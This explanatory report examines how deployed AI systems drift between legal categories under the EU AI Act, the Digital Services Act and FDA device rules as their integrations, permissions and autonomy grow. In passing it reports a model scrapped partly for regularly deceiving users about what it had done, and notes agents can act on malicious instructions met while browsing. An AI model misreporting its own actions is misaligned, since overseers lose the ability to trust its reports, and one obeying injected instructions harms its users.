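# How AI systems move between governance categories as their autonomy grows

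## How rules sort AI systems, and one assistant as an example

Many laws and policies on artificial intelligence (AI) sort systems into categories, such as "high-risk", which determine what the firm selling a system and the organisation using it must do. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Firms usually settle a system's category before it goes into use, based on what the system is at that point and what it is for, but systems now change a good deal afterwards. A company may buy a chatbot to summarise documents, connect it to the staff's email a few months later, then allow it to send messages, and eventually let it work through a task list with nobody watching. Drift is a change in a deployed system, or in its use, after which the assigned category no longer matches what the system does.

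### Why rules use categories

A legislature could regulate AI without categories by ordering everyone to take reasonable care and leaving the courts to decide, case by case, what that required. Lawyers call an open-ended command like this a standard, and a command with its content fixed in advance a rule. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to think through the cases beforehand, while standards cost more later, because each person has to work out what the law requires before acting and a judge has to work it out again afterwards. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can cheaply find out how it applies to their plans. Under rules that sort AI systems into categories, a firm about to sell exam-scoring software can look up its category before launch and learn which documents, tests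 and controls the law requires.

The other reason is to keep controls in proportion to risk. Most AI systems pose little or no risk, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's public overview of the law, and controls that make sense for exam scoring would be wasted on a spam filter. For the same reason, the Act's preamble states that rules should match "the intensity and scope of the risks" (Recital 26, European Commission online edition).

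A rule with fixed content also catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones, which Kaplow discusses as over- and underinclusiveness. The AI Act is quite exposed to this problem because its risk levels rest on an abstract assessment that the legislature and the Commission made in advance, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out. Neither body has presented a specific method for calculating risk. The Act also provides less certainty than it appears to. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how practitioners classify AI systems with a web-based decision tool, describes the Act's classification logic as complex and says that applying it takes specialised expertise. Still, a firm can take a hard classification question to a lawyer before launch, and the lawyer has much more guidance to work from than under a bare duty of reasonable care.

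### Triggers, autonomy, integration and the perimeter

A trigger is the fact that puts a system into a category or moves it to another, and one law can combine several kinds. A function-based trigger depends on the task people use the system for, such as ranking job applicants. A capability-based trigger depends on what the model or system can do, which regulators measure directly or through a stand-in such as the amount of computation used in training. A deployment-based trigger depends on how an organisation has set up and uses the system, such as what permissions it has, whether a person approves its actions, and how many users it has.

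Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out steps without a person approving each one. The Act uses the word in a similar sense, with Recital 12 referring to some degree of independence from human involvement. The more fashionable word, "agentic", is less helpful. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found companies applying it to anything from simple chat assistants to systems that start actions themselves and run for long periods without direct supervision. The brief suggests asking what a system can start alone and what needs a person's approval, which is much easier to answer than whether it counts as an agent.

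People easily confuse autonomy with capability, and some researchers link the two deliberately. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy arrive as general capabilities improve. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead treat autonomy as a design decision. They grade it by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their running example is a research agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same at all five levels. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms while the user plans the work and does most of it. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans the work, carries it out and asks the user questions.

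The two views are partly compatible. People are more tempted to leave a system unsupervised when its model is stronger, but somebody still has to decide to do so, and a weak system can run unsupervised if its task is simple enough. Capability tests therefore don't fully measure autonomy, and Feng and colleagues want evaluators to measure separately how much user involvement an agent needs.

An integration is a connection that lets a system read from or act on another system, such as email, files or payments. Integrations too can vary independently of autonomy. Feng and colleagues imagine a highly autonomous agent that runs in the background all day without supervision but can use only a calculator. Another agent may have many tools and still stop to ask its user for feedback. Integrations matter for classification because they change the effects of a system's output. *From Linear Risk to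 Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that a model that looks low-risk in isolation may produce high-risk outcomes once somebody builds it into a larger decision process.

The regulatory perimeter is the line between the activities or firms that a set of rules covers and those it does not. The term comes from financial supervision. In Britain, the government and Parliament set the perimeter, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has powers to protect consumers and markets within it. A firm can be on both sides at once. The FCA's *Perimeter report 2018/19* notes that firms the FCA authorises also carry out activities that need no authorisation, and that the FCA has more limited powers over those activities.

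### The layout of the EU AI Act

The Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. The risk levels for systems are usually shown as a four-level pyramid.

In its top tier, the Act prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education. The ninth prohibition covers AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, added this prohibition, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

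High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties, including risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider must also show, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets the requirements. A system can qualify as high-risk under EU product-safety law or through its use in one of eight listed areas, subject to a more detailed test. The European Commission's examples include software that scores exams, sorts CVs for recruitment or rates people's credit. None of these duties applies yet. The amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late.

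The next level down covers systems with transparency duties only. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate synthetic content must mark it as such. The pyramid is a little misleading here, because a high-risk system can owe these transparency duties too. All remaining uses fall into the bottom level, which the European Parliament briefing labels "not regulated", although one light duty applies to every system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that providers and professional users must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they need not guarantee any particular level of it. Data protection law also still applies.

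The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms can build into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. Developers of all such models must provide some documentation, and heavier duties apply to the most capable models, classed as models "with systemic risk". The main criterion is the amount of computation used in training. A model is presumed to belong in the class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate a model itself. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when one firm builds an assistant on another firm's model, the model and the system are both regulated. The two firms may have quite different obligations.

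Article 3 of the Act defines the provider as the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses the system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. If a bank buys a credit-scoring product, the bank is the deployer and the software company that sells it is the provider. The provider also states the system's intended purpose in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, and much of the system's classification depends on that statement.

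The layout has no separate category for autonomous systems. The Act does not define "agent", and Nannini and colleagues regard the omission as deliberate, since the legislature wanted a definition that would survive changes in technology. The Act defines an AI system as one with "varying levels of autonomy", which covers both software that requests confirmation of every action and software that never does. This definition brings autonomous systems under the Act but doesn't determine which category they belong in.

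Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the Act's approach rests on three unstated assumptions: that a system's boundaries can be identified when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides cleanly between the parties. They accept that this approach may work for many conventional systems but argue that it becomes brittle once a system acts and adapts by itself. The Act does have provisions for later change, so the assumptions are perhaps better read as a default than as an oversight, though this default puts most of the regulatory work at the start of a system's life.

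### Why finance is the comparison

Other fields have had to deal with activity that changes after the rules are written, and finance has the longest measured record of it. Loans and deposits are recorded in accounts, so economists have been able to measure, over decades, how much business moved to firms outside a rule after the rule tightened. Nobody can have done this yet for AI under the Act's high-risk duties, which do not apply until late 2027. Financial regulators also track the boundary itself. The FCA began publishing an annual report on its perimeter in 2019, when its chief executive, Andrew Bailey, said that the boundary was "being constantly tested". A year later, the FCA's *Perimeter report 2019/20* described firms, some of them acting deliberately, that offered products similar to regulated ones but outside the rules. The March 2026 edition has 29 entries, including one about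 consumers who ask general-purpose chatbots for help with financial decisions. The comparison with AI is imperfect because financial business often crosses the boundary by moving to a different firm, whereas an AI system can change while keeping the same owner and product name.

### A constructed example: one assistant in five stages

In this hypothetical example, an employer with 2,000 staff and 30,000 job applicants a year buys an assistant from a software vendor. The vendor sells the assistant under its own name and runs it on a general-purpose model that a separate developer trained using 5 × 10^25 operations. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider of the system, the employer is its deployer, and the developer is the provider of the model. The assistant then changes as follows.

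| Stage | Model | What the assistant can read | What it does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original model, 5 × 10^25 operations | Text that staff paste in | Answers questions about that text | Ask each question |
| 2 | Same as stage 1 | Also the web and company files | Searches, then answers | Ask each question |
| 3 | Same as stage 1 | Also recruitment records | Also compares applicants | Request each comparison |
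| 4 | Stronger model, also under 10^26 operations | Same as stage 3 | Also sends emails and books interviews | Approve each email and booking |
| 5 | Same as stage 4 | Same as stage 3 | Same as stage 4 | Write standing instructions; approvals are off |

Different people make these changes, mostly for practical reasons. At stage 2, the employer's IT department turns on web search and connects the assistant to the shared drive because staff are tired of pasting in text. At stage 3, the recruitment team asks for a connection to its own records. A recruiter can now ask which of forty applicants for a warehouse job have run a night shift, and get a comparison with the relevant lines from each CV.

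Stage 4 results from two changes that happen to coincide. The vendor replaces the model in an ordinary product update, and the employer gives the assistant access to email and the interview calendar. The assistant drafts an invitation, which goes out only after a recruiter reads it and presses a button.

The approvals soon become a chore. Thirty thousand applicants a year is about 115 every working day, so approving just one email to each takes a recruiter nearly two hours a day at a minute per approval. At stage 5 the team turns the approval step off and gives the assistant a standing instruction to compare each day's new applicants with the job description and book interviews with the strongest. A recruiter may now first see an applicant's name in the calendar on the morning of the interview. The model, the records and the access to email are the same as at stage 4.

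## How a tool in use gains autonomy

The recruiters' decision to turn off approvals mattered so much because their assistant could already read applicants' files and send email. Changes to deployed tools often build on each other like this, and the people who make them may work in different departments or companies.

Two agents launched in September 2026, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, act through accounts that the user connects. Dots run inside ChatGPT and keep working on standing assignments after the user closes the app (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026). For example, a user can ask a dot to watch an internet bill and look for a better deal if the price goes up. Muse can use other apps to send emails and make payments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026).

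### Six routes

Some of the changes below add autonomy directly, while others widen what a system can do with the autonomy it already has.

A new integration is the easiest change to notice. A user or an IT department usually adds it by picking an app from a list and signing in. But that list can leave out other ways a tool reaches the same data. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated connection, through a web browser with the user's login, or by running code with the user's access tokens. An employer that reviews only the dedicated connections would miss the other two. Dots can now sign in to websites with a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), so a dot may not need a dedicated connection at all. The firm that runs the connected system can sometimes see more of what an AI product does. Atlassian, which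 makes the work-tracking program Jira, lets a customer's administrators control which AI products connect and see what those products do there. Users can also limit what an integration can reach. Muse users can set up a separate email address for the agent and give it particular messages instead of the whole inbox (Bell, 2026, *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*).

A tool's permissions can widen while its list of integrations stays the same, as when an assistant that could read a calendar is also allowed to edit it. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from the US standards agency NIST, sorts tools by whether they can only read, can write within limits, or can write freely, and by whether they work in a trusted environment. An administrator or user normally grants the extra permission, and the clearest record of it is in the employer's own settings. A vendor can also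 change what is available to all its customers at once. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced in December 2026 that Dots were on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise. A company that bought a chatbot may therefore have agents without having chosen to get them, although users still choose which apps to connect.

Memory is harder to notice because, once the vendor adds the feature, users fill it through ordinary use. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes Dots as persistent agents that retain context and keep working over time. Stein links memory to the size of the goals an agent can pursue, because an agent that keeps its notes can continue a project too long for the model to process at once. Memory could also change how the recruitment assistant treats applicants. Suppose a recruiter turns down several applicants who live far from the warehouse. An assistant with memory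 might begin to rank distant applicants lower, and an administrator who checked the settings would see no change.

The vendor, or the developer that supplies the vendor, decides when to swap the model. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives reassured users at the launch that Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra. A day earlier, the company had announced that it was scrapping the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. If OpenAI had put that model into Dots, every user's agent might have suddenly become less reliable while keeping the same apps and permissions. Users may learn of a swap only from a release note or from odd behaviour.

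A tool gains autonomy most directly when its user stops approving its steps. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users of Dots define what the agent may do alone and can add their own rules, and a separate check runs before the agent acts. Purchases through ChatGPT's wallet feature still need the user's approval. Bell's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails* (2026) reports that Muse can also perform tasks autonomously if the user trusts it to. The product's vendor can often tell when approvals are off, but the firm that supplies the underlying model may not be able to, because a customer's staff may review the output later in a system the firm cannot access.

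Finally, people can chain tools together. The journalist Casey Newton had his dot help fill in an insurance broker's document, and the dot found the lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents. Each step is a modest lookup, but together they do a piece of office work. Chaining can also create risks that no single tool carries. Stein notes that an agent is more likely to meet malicious instructions when it browses the open web, and that it can act on them only if it also has a tool for acting, such as email. A web-search tool and an email tool may each pass a security review without anyone having reviewed them together. Some chains start without a person. *Agents @ Work* (2026), a statistics page from Composio, a company that connects agents to apps, counted more than 30 million events, such as new emails and submitted forms, that set off agent runs in one week.

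Hardly anyone can observe a whole chain. Each app's operator has a record of the requests to that app. Even the model developer may hold only fragments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that the company cannot reliably tell which of the requests from customers' software belong to the same session. To reconstruct one run, a regulator would probably have to ask several firms for their logs.

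### The growth in tools that act

Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, counted tools available to AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software. A developer publishes a small program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools, such as one for reading files and another for editing them. Stein found 73,338 candidates on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and on Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Stein removed duplicates and servers with no GitHub stars, then used a language model to screen out documentation and unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

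The language model then put each tool into one of three classes from the NIST document. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. To check the model's classifications, fourteen people with postgraduate training in machine learning each classified 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein used monthly download counts from the two main public registries for such software as a proxy for use. These counts covered 3,854 of the servers.

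The number of tools grew from roughly 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Over the full 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of all downloads, and from 21% to 71% of downloads of tools from registered companies. Only 36% of the tools on offer are action tools, but developers install them far more often than the rest.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a blog post about the same study, gives the starting share as 24%. Neither the post nor the paper explains the gap, but they probably use different versions of the data, because they also differ on other figures that should be identical. For January 2025, the paper counts 47 servers able to make payments and the post counts 46. The share of all servers found to have been written with AI assistance is 28% in the paper and 29% in the post. There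 were few downloads in the first months, so a small correction could easily move the starting share by three points. Both versions end at 65%, so the rise is around 40 points in either case.

Browser and computer control account for much of the rise. General-purpose tools, which Stein defines as those that work in an open environment such as the web, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. They are harder to govern than narrow tools. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious use and risk, but a browser tool can download a needed file or malware, and whoever approves it cannot tell in advance which sites the agent will visit.

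The download figures have real weaknesses. Stein treats one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so installing a server with four reading tools and six action tools counts as 60% action use even if the agent only ever reads. Thirteen servers make up 79% of the downloads from one of the two registries, so a few wrong labels could shift the totals. The figures also leave out ready-made connections inside products such as Claude's chat app. The study recorded each server's tools only once, so it cannot show an individual server gaining new ones. It is evidence of what developers install for agents in general, and only indirect evidence of drift in any particular deployed system.

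*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), a later study by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, found 696,291 tools in May 2026, far more than Stein's total. However, Cohere searched seven directories, so much of the difference may reflect a wider search. Only 2.6% of the tools could carry out a whole task from the US government's database of occupations. Many of the others handle a small part of a task, so an agent will usually need several tools to do a recognisable piece of someone's job.

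### What agents do with the tools

Firms that carry agents' traffic can count actual calls (individual requests to an app), and their figures are quite different. Composio found that 93% of calls in the week before its November 2026 update were reads. The rest were split fairly evenly among creating, updating and deleting data. The ratio depends heavily on the type of work. Composio recorded 108 reads for every write in calendars, 44 in email, 7 in commerce and finance, and fewer than 2 in customer support. Atlassian reports that nearly a third of the calls through its own MCP server are writes. The server handles more than five million calls each working day, so this amounts to roughly 1.6 million changes a day to customers' records. The share of writes may be higher there because people use Jira largely to log and update work.

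These numbers are compatible with Stein's. A download happens when somebody installs a server, while a call happens each time an agent uses a tool, which may be never or thousands of times per installation. Agents also tend to look at many things before they change one. In addition, software and IT tools make up 90% of Stein's downloads, while communication apps are the largest category at Composio. Most likely, developers increasingly equip agents to act, but the agents still use most of their calls to look things up.

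A low share of writes is not very reassuring, though. Suppose the recruitment assistant at stage 5 opens 115 new applications in a day, books five interviews and sends five invitations. Reads make up 92% of its calls that day, close to Composio's average, but the other 8% determine who gets an interview. Neither measure captures autonomy, because a recruiter could have approved all ten writes or none of them.

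### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study measures autonomy more directly. Its most detailed data come from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, whose sessions Anthropic can follow from start to finish. Anthropic timed each turn, the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile, or about one turn in a thousand) nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and almost every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of the user base changed the mix of sessions, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects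 to more tightly defined work.

The increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users' growing trust and ambition and improvements to the product contributed to it, along with better models. It also argues that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them, citing the evaluator METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete. Autonomy could therefore keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving.

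Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Some of the increase may come from users adjusting the default to suit themselves, but selection may also contribute. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

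Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people shift with experience from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, the auto-approval figure alone exaggerates any fall in oversight. Approval in advance clearly declines, but some of the attention that went into it seems to move to monitoring.

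It is uncertain how much autonomy a tool gains through use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs that need more steering. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

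Interruption also works best where people can undo mistakes. Programmers can test code and reverse a bad change before release, and Anthropic warns that the pattern may not carry over to fields where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it. The recruitment assistant's mistakes are harder to undo, because a recruiter cannot recall an invitation that an applicant has already read. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls from customers' own software, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That average is encouraging for agents overall, but it offers little reassurance about an assistant whose main output is email.

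In the same sample, people had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifying model sometimes found human involvement where there was none. However, Stein cites a survey of organisations that deploy agents in which 68% typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

Newer evidence mostly concerns how much people use these agents. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 reports that users average 20 hours a week with the tool. Newcomers gain experience quickly at that rate, so the share of sessions without approvals may well have risen since February. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study from outside Anthropic by Jellyfish Research, combines Claude Code's usage logs with GitHub activity records to examine turn length and supervision. This suggests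 that an employer with the same logs could check how its own staff supervise the agent.

### What developers disclose

An employer or regulator without such logs has to rely on what developers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of a project by researchers at several universities, collects this information for 30 prominent agents. It finds that most developers share little about safety, evaluations and effects on society, and far more about product features. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. By publication 23% had responded, and only four of the 30 had made substantive comments. Without public evidence, a customer can't tell whether a developer ran the tests.

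The Index also grades autonomy on a five-level scale. Agents for business customers operate at levels 1 to 2 during design and at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. An assessor who examined such an agent only during design could underestimate its autonomy in use by several levels. Browser agents operate at levels 4 to 5, and users have little chance to intervene partway through a task.

Even a full index entry may not show a product's level of autonomy in a particular workplace. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* page places that product anywhere from level 2 to level 4. The user can take over the work, or the agent can ask for feedback and, in some cases, go ahead if no one answers. Two employers with the same subscription could use it at different levels, depending partly on how quickly their staff reply.

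## General assistants and the rules for search, health and finance

Adding a function to a general assistant can bring it under rules written for a different kind of product. A chatbot starts to resemble a search engine when it searches the web, or a medical device when it reads blood tests. The best-documented case is ChatGPT, which the European Union now regulates as a very large search engine.

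### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has formally designated them. The Commission made its first designations in April 2023, naming 17 platforms and two search engines, Google Search and Bing, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations*.

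OpenAI added a full search function to ChatGPT on 31 October 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), the company opened it to all logged-in users that December and to people without an account in February 2025. ChatGPT can start a search by itself when a question seems to need one, so people could become search engine users without changing how they used the chatbot.

Search engines must publish their EU user numbers at least every six months. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million users for ChatGPT Search as of 31 October 2024. That figure presumably counts earlier web features, since ChatGPT Search launched that day. The average for the six months to March 2025 was 41.3 million, just under the threshold. OpenAI published the next figure, 120.4 million, on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's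 *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*.

The Commission then had to decide whether the service was a search engine. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said large language models needed "case-by-case" analysis, according to GDN Online. In February 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that the Commission aimed to finish by the end of March (Stieffatre, 2026, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*). It missed that target by five months. In April, OpenAI published a new average of about 159 million users. In *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*, Brandstätter (2026) expected the figure to renew the debate. It was already well above the 119 million that the Commission listed for Bing.

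The European Commission made the decision on 31 August 2026. According to *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the three services have four months to comply with the extra duties, which therefore start at the turn of the year. ChatGPT has kept growing. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports 185.6 million average monthly search users for the six months to September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

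The length of the delay depends on the starting date. The six-month average rose by 79 million between March and September 2025, or about 13 million a month, so it probably passed 45 million in April or May.

| Starting point | Date | Time until designation | Time until duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT search | 31 October 2024 | 22 months | 26 months |
| Six-month average passes 45 million (estimate) | April or May 2025 | 15–16 months | 19–20 months |
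| OpenAI publishes a figure above 45 million | 22 October 2025 | 10 months | 14 months |

About five months of this delay came from the reporting cycle, because OpenAI did not have to publish anything between its spring and autumn figures. Under the law, as reproduced on legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* page, the Commission can also use other information to designate a service, but in practice it relies heavily on what companies declare. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission publishes these counts without endorsing the method behind them. This reliance on companies' own figures is a weakness of user counts as a trigger, especially when only some of a product's functions count toward the total.

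WhatsApp entered the same tier in January 2026, when the Commission designated it because Channels, a broadcasting feature added to the messaging app, had 51.7 million monthly users in the EU.

### Whether a service that writes answers is a search engine

ChatGPT is far above the threshold by OpenAI's own figures, so the Commission probably spent most of the ten months after October 2025 on the legal question of whether ChatGPT is a search engine. The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format" in which they can find related information. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the definition in full. The words "in any format" strongly support the Commission's case, because a written summary is a format just as a list of links is.

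Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT with web access fits the definition of a search engine comfortably. Publishers can keep their sites out of its results, but they can do the same with Google, which itself indexes only a fraction of the web. A recital in the AI Act also supports their argument, because it treats a chatbot that searches all websites and merges what it finds into one answer as a way of providing a search engine.

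The strongest objection concerns the word "intermediary". Marco Bassini of Tilburg University notes in *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* (Il Sole 24 Ore) that an intermediary is supposed to stay essentially neutral towards content that other people produce. ChatGPT composes most of its output itself, which can look more like editorial work. The layout of the DSA adds to the difficulty because it lists three kinds of intermediary (those that transmit data, cache it or host it for users) and does not place search engines under any of them.

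Lorente and Gardhouse classify search engines as hosting services because they store users' queries, and they apply the same reasoning to ChatGPT's stored prompts. This is a bit strained, since few people who type a question are asking anyone to store it. But the same objection applies to Google and Bing, which the DSA clearly covers, so it is a weak reason for excluding ChatGPT from the DSA.

The argument is much harder to make when ChatGPT answers from its training alone. Lorente and Gardhouse think this should count too, because the model holds a compressed version of much of the web and serves the same need for information. But the definition requires a search of websites, which a model without web access can't perform. If the definition covered such answers, it could cover almost any online chatbot trained on web text. The Commission avoided the problem by calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service"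 that responds to prompts in several ways, "including by searching the web".

Courts may still have to settle the matter. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued for designation six months before it happened, noted that no court had interpreted the definition for generative AI. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their designations. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was preparing to meet the extra requirements, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*.

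The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT a platform, the category for services that spread their users' content to the public. Lorente and Gardhouse think part of it qualifies, because paying users can publish custom versions of ChatGPT that any registered user can find. One drawback, according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, is that platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users post, so applying it to a chatbot would suggest that the model's output is somebody else's content.

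A Commission source explained the conclusion to Stieffatre more simply, saying that ChatGPT can send people to websites, as a search engine does. The source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as X's chatbot Grok is. The same model could therefore fall into different categories depending on the product it is part of.

### What designation leaves unclear

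The Commission designated "ChatGPT", but the user count that justified the decision covers only ChatGPT search. Bassini asks whether the duties apply to the whole service or just to the functions that resemble a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries, so the answer greatly affects how much of ChatGPT's use the duties cover.

According to The Next Web, which drew on reporting by Politico, a request for the names of candidates in a local election, for example, should now fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. A user could easily do both in one chat. Christel Schaldemose, one of the DSA's main negotiators in the European Parliament, said that risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency, fall outside the strongest duties. In early September the Commission had still not published the full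 decision, so outside lawyers could only guess at its scope.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe how the designation might extend to ChatGPT's chat function. A designated service must assess risks from its "related systems" as well as from the service itself, and the chat function may be such a system. They also cite a precedent for a narrower reading, the Commission's decision to designate Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging. Snapchat's users can tell which of the two they are using, but ChatGPT can switch between searching and answering from memory within a conversation, so a narrow reading would be awkward to apply.

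The designation also requires OpenAI to assess risks every year, and again before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on them, according to Slaughter and May (2026). The law firm expects this to be more demanding for AI providers than for traditional platforms because AI models and features change so quickly. OpenAI must also undergo independent audits, give approved researchers access to data and publish a repository of the adverts it shows. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue, but enforcement takes time. PPC Land notes that the Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it two years later for a poor risk assessment.

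### Medical records and the boundary of device rules

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a dedicated space within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026 (Medical Economics, 2026). Users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* says the assistant can then help them understand recent test results, prepare for appointments or compare insurance options. More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. Someone who could already ask what high cholesterol means can now connect their records and ask what their own results over the past four years mean.

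In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on its intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition in 2016. The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and decision-support software in January 2026, the month ChatGPT Health appeared.

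Wellness software stays outside the device rules if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The 2026 guidance also extends this treatment to more low-risk wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, provided that their makers offer them only for wellness. Such a product can suggest that a user see a doctor, but it is much less likely to stay outside the rules if it names a disease or recommends a treatment.

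Decision-support software has to meet four conditions to stay outside:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, who makes the decision.
- It lets that professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of mainly relying on it.

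The FDA relaxed its approach here too, and does not intend to enforce the device rules merely because software offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. But this exemption is of little use to ChatGPT Health because its users are patients. The same comment on a blood test might be exempt when a doctor reads it but not when the patient does. A separate exemption for electronic health records doesn't cover software that interprets the records for diagnosis or treatment.

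OpenAI therefore depends heavily on how it describes and designs the product. It states that Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, OpenAI's executives repeated this when they later made the feature widely available. By then, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health.

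The disclaimer carries legal weight, but the FDA can also infer a product's intended use from its design and marketing. Suppose a user's record shows rising blood sugar. If an assistant explains the test and suggests questions for the doctor, there is a fairly good case that it falls outside the rules. If it routinely tells such users that they have diabetes and proposes a dose of medicine, the disclaimer becomes much less convincing. A general model can give both kinds of answer in one chat, and a follow-up question from the user may be enough to move it from the first to the second.

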